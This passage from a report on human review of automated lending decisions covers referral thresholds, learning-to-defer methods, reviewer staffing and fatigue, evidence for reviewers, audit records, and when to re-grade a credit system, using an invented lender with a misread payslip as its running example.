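| Applicant's request | Applicants may know facts that the lender lacks | People who don't realise there is an error |

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes a common way to set a score band. The system accepts cases that score above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and sends the rest to human reviewers. Moving the thresholds changes both the accuracy and the number of reviews, so a designer can plot one against the other and choose a balance. The researchers tested this on a system that matches records, where a reviewer can often establish the right answer. A loan officer can't look up whether someone will repay, so a wider band may improve accuracy less in lending.

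A score band finds ambiguous applicants but may miss unusual ones. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes a method that covers both by listing the outcomes that fit each case. For a loan, the list could contain "repays", "defaults", both or neither. If it contains exactly one outcome, the system decides automatically. The system sends the case to a person if the list contains both outcomes, which means the case is ambiguous, or neither, which means it is unlike the earlier data.

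Neither method is likely to refer the applicant with the misread payslip, because an income of €2,400 is ordinary and the resulting debt ratio of 43.75% is well above the 40% limit. Comparing documents works better. Suppose misread payslips cause 60 wrong refusals among the 2,000 automatic rejections, and a comparison with bank statements flags 150 of the rejections, including 45 of the wrong ones. At 20 minutes a file, officers who catch 85% of errors would review the flagged files in 50 hours and prevent about 38 wrong refusals. Reviewing all 2,000 rejections would prevent 51 but take 667 hours.

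Lonkar points out that a missing confidence score is not a score of zero, and that a policy must specify what happens when the score is missing. For an income field, sending the file to a person is a safe default. Lonkar also wants systems to report consistency checks separately from the extracted value, because figures can agree by coincidence even when the document doesn't support one of them.

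A trigger for vulnerable applicants is harder to write. A lender could search bank statements for signs of illness or bereavement, but that would mean processing very sensitive data to decide who needs protection. Asking applicants whether they want to mention special circumstances is less intrusive. The lender can also use facts it already needs, such as irregular income. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) describes a self-employed worker whose income varies monthly but who keeps a cash reserve and meets every regular payment. A traditional model may favour people with fixed salaries, but an officer could take the reserve into account.

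Some facts reach the lender only if the applicant mentions them. A bank adviser told Züger and colleagues about a man who had accepted a severance payment and would start drawing his pension in ten months. The payment easily covered those months, but the rating system treated him as having no income. At the lenders in that study, someone re-examines a red result only if front-desk staff spot an exception or the customer expressly asks.

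### What the rule leaves out

A lender can't use the routing rule to determine whether an applicant has a right to review. An applicant who has that right must get a review even if its expected value is only €18.

An average error rate can also hide a group for which review is worthwhile. Suppose review cuts the error rate on 1,000 rejected applications from 8% to 5%. For the 100 applicants with thin credit files, it cuts the rate from 20% to 10%, and for the other 900, from about 6.7% to 4.4%. A lender that looked only at the average would review nobody, even though reviewing the 100 applicants with thin files would be worth the cost.

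Sending more people from one group to an officer can disadvantage them too. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) argue that applicants from under-represented groups are more likely to get uncertain predictions. If the lender sends uncertain cases to manual review, these applicants wait longer and depend more on which officer they get. The researchers examine two designs under UK law. "Selective abstention" withholds an uncertain prediction from the officer, while "selective friction" shows it with a warning. They find a risk of unlawful discrimination in both but consider friction easier to justify. It is uncertain whether friction improves decisions.

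The invented lender's officers do see the system's recommendation, so its process is closer to friction. But referred applicants still wait while others get an answer in seconds. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found a related problem with accuracy. When a model abstains on uncertain cases, its average accuracy on the rest generally rises, but the accuracy gap between groups can widen. A lender should compare referral rates, waiting times and errors across groups, as far as it can legally hold the necessary data.

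The rule also depends on an estimate of the error rate, which is least useful when the system is confidently wrong. An income of €2,400 looks plausible, so the estimated chance of error is close to zero and the rule won't refer the case, even if a review costs very little.

### Models that learn when to defer

Machine-learning researchers call the same choice "learning to defer": a system learns from data when to pass a case to a person. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most of this work involves one model and one person, and derives the rule from past cases with known answers. Some recent studies add limits on workload. The approach is hard to apply to lending because refused applicants leave no repayment record.

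*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns while it operates and refers cases to experts who have a queue. Under the best policy, the system refers a case when the expected cost of an error exceeds the marginal cost of review, which includes the delay that one more case causes for others. Suppose a backlog at the invented lender raises the cost of each review by €30, to €70. The lender would then no longer refer the case with conflicting documents, where review is worth €60.

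Reviewing fewer applications when the queue is long makes sense during a busy week. Over a longer period, a lender could employ too few officers and use the resulting backlog to justify reviewing less. The lender should therefore set its review triggers based on a normal queue, and treat a lasting backlog as a reason to hire more officers or take in fewer applications.

Saketos and colleagues also assume that the experts are always right. On that assumption, reviewing the case with an 8% error rate would be worth €48, and the lender would refer it. But the officers in the example lower the error rate only to 5%, so the review is worth €18. A lender that copied the rule without measuring its officers' accuracy would send them too many cases.

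Their system learns the right answer only for cases it refers for review. If its early results overstate the model's accuracy on one type of case, it may stop referring that type and never receive the evidence that would correct the estimate. To avoid this, their algorithm uses a deliberately low estimate of accuracy until enough reviews are complete. They tested it on mathematical and medical questions, not loans, but a lender that never checks its automatic rejections has the same problem.

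A random sample is a simple remedy. Reviewing 100 of the 2,000 automatic rejections takes about 33 hours a month. If 3% of the rejections are wrong and the officers can recognise the errors, they have only about a 5% chance of finding none in the sample.

### Before the decision, afterwards or on appeal

Review before the decision can stop a wrong refusal from reaching the applicant. It is also the only kind that counts as human involvement under the ICO's draft. However, it delays applicants, including those the officer approves without changes. It suits large loans and applications with conflicting documents, where an early check can prevent a costly mistake.

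A lender can also review refusals after sending them, without waiting for complaints. This works well for a random sample, since applicants get a quick answer and the lender can reopen any wrong decision and look for the same fault elsewhere. The review may come too late for someone who has already taken a more expensive loan. Later review is also a poor way to catch wrong approvals, because the contract may already bind the lender. Spot checks don't replace the right to human intervention, as the ICO notes, because the applicant doesn't initiate them.

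An applicant who appeals can add evidence, such as a severance agreement. If an officer signed the refusal, a different officer should handle the appeal, because people tend to defend their own decisions. Appeals help only applicants who ask for them, so they work best alongside checks that the lender starts itself.

### Staffing the invented lender

The invented lender's officers now spend five minutes on each referral. Suppose a proper review takes 20 minutes, which covers comparing the documents, checking debts, reading the system's reasons, considering unusual circumstances and recording the result. A full-time reviewer has about 125 hours a month for reviews after leave, training and meetings.

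| Monthly work | Files | Minutes each | Hours | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 3,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 8.00 |
| Requests from refused applicants | 192 | 45 | 144 | 1.15 |
| Automatic rejections with conflicting documents | 150 | 20 | 50 | 0.40 |
| Random sample of automatic rejections | 100 | 20 | 33 | 0.27 |
| Total | 3,442 | | 1,227 | 9.82 |

The lender needs about ten reviewers for this plan, and a few more to cover illness and busy weeks. If it had to review all 2,000 automatic rejections before sending them, those reviews would take about 667 hours, the work of 5.3 reviewers. They would replace the work in the last two rows and bring the total to about 14.5 reviewers.

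Twenty minutes is a short time for a review. Züger and colleagues report that the risk analysts in the German study usually decide one or two cases a day, although some of the loans they assess are far larger. At two cases a day, the invented lender would need about 71 analysts for its referrals.

Suppose the lender employs four reviewers for the 3,000 referrals instead of eight. They have 500 hours, enough to review 1,500 files properly. The other 1,500 wait, and another 3,000 arrive the next month. Managers can see the backlog but not the errors that hurried reviewers miss, so they ask for faster work. The reviewers could clear each month's files by spending the full 20 minutes on 1,421 of them and signing the other 1,579 after one minute each. Nobody would have decided to stop reviewing, and the average of ten minutes a file would hide that more than half the files got only one.

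The lender would do better to choose openly which 1,500 files get a proper review. It could then treat the rest as automated decisions, if it has a legal basis for them and provides the safeguards. Without that basis, it has to hire more reviewers or lend more slowly.

Long days can have the same effect as a shortage. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models people whose performance changes as their workload builds up, and sets upper and lower limits on how much work they get. A lender could cap each officer at 18 files a day, which is six hours' work at 20 minutes each. Files above the cap should wait until the next day, and the system should not automatically refuse them overnight.

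### What a reviewer needs

Even with 20 minutes, an officer can't find the payslip error if the screen shows only €2,400. Lonkar proposes giving reviewers an "evidence packet" with the extracted value, the exact text in the document and its position on the page. It also includes any conversion the software applied, the software's confidence and the results of consistency checks. Keeping the text separate from the conversion helps reviewers locate the fault. If a payslip shows "4.200,00" and the software records €4.20, it may have read every character correctly and then applied the wrong number format.

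The officer also needs the main reasons for the recommendation, since in an earlier experiment, evaluators who saw such reasons made better decisions about when to override. The officer must have the practical as well as the formal authority to correct the income, rerun the calculation and approve the loan without asking a manager each time.

Officers also need to know that a reasonable override won't count against them. The UK regulator made this point in a 2019 article, which Data Protection Report summarised in *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). Züger and colleagues found that staff who fear serious consequences for a single mistake may be less willing to depart from the system's recommendation.

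Ordinary performance data add to that fear, because they show defaults on loans that an officer approved against the system's advice, but not the wrong rejections that an officer confirmed. An officer who wants a clean record therefore has an incentive to agree with every recommended rejection. To remove this incentive, a lender can judge officers across many files by the checks they made and the reasons they gave at the time. It should ask for a short reason whether they agree or disagree with the system, so that agreeing isn't quicker. Someone else should still check a sample of the overrides for favouritism.

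### Records that prove a review took place

A general statement that staff check the system's output proves very little. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. Those answers don't show what anyone did with a particular case. In its draft guidance, the ICO asks organisations to record how a person was involved in each decision.

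For a credit decision, a useful record would contain:

- the system's version, recommendation and main reasons;
- the documents the officer opened, and when;
- the figures the officer compared or corrected;
- any new information from the applicant;
- the result, the reason for it and the officer's authority to approve the loan.

For the misread payslip, the entry could be short: "Income corrected from €2,400 to €4,200 after checking payslip and bank statement. Debt ratio now 25%. Approved." An auditor could repeat the check in a minute or two. A log showing only that the officer opened the payslip would be weaker evidence of a check, because people can open a document without reading it.

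Lonkar separates four results of a review: the reviewer corrects a machine error, accepts one, changes a correct output, or passes an unresolved case to someone else. The lender's ordinary records show which outputs officers changed and which cases they passed on. The lender also needs a second reviewer on a sample of files, or planted errors, to tell accepted errors from justified agreement.

### When to grade the system again

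A grade describes a system and its users at one moment, so a grade reviewed annually can be out of date for months. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that, under the US framework, a bank may assess each use before deployment and again when a material change occurs. The framework leaves banks to decide what counts as material. For a credit system, at least five kinds of change should each lead to a new grade.

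A new version of a payslip reader might misread fewer digits but confuse gross and net pay more often. The lender should separately test each field that affects decisions, because average accuracy can improve while accuracy on the income field gets worse. Even if the new version makes no errors on 200 payslips, its true error rate could be as high as about 1.5%. Smaller updates may need only a limited test. Quirini and colleagues periodically fine-tune their generative model on past decisions to adjust its tone and format, without changing the decision rules. For such an update, the lender could retest the explanations and leave the engine's grade unchanged.

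Suppose an agent that could only request missing documents gains permission to close files after 14 days. The model hasn't changed, but the agent can now end an application. The lender should grade the new permission before switching it on.

A vendor can replace the language model inside a product without changing the product's name or screens. The lender's contract should require notice early enough to test the replacement. According to Morrison Foerster, the US framework also suggests revisiting privacy when the model, provider, data or purpose changes.

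If officers usually overturn 18 recommended rejections a month, a fall to 12 could plausibly be due to chance, but a fall to nine or fewer would happen by chance only about 1.5% of the time. After a fall that large, the lender should run a planted-error test before using the lower rate to justify cutting staff.

**Staff start to treat an assistant's output as final.** This change is the easiest to miss because nothing new is installed when it happens. For example, a lender might introduce a tool that summarises files. At first, officers open the original documents in 80% of cases, but a year later they do so in 30%. The tool's permissions are the same, but the lender now relies on it much more.

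A lender can watch for growing reliance on an AI summary tool by tracking how often officers open the source documents. If they start opening them much less often, the lender should grade the tool as part of the decision and have officers check the documents themselves until it has tested what they miss when they rely on the summaries.
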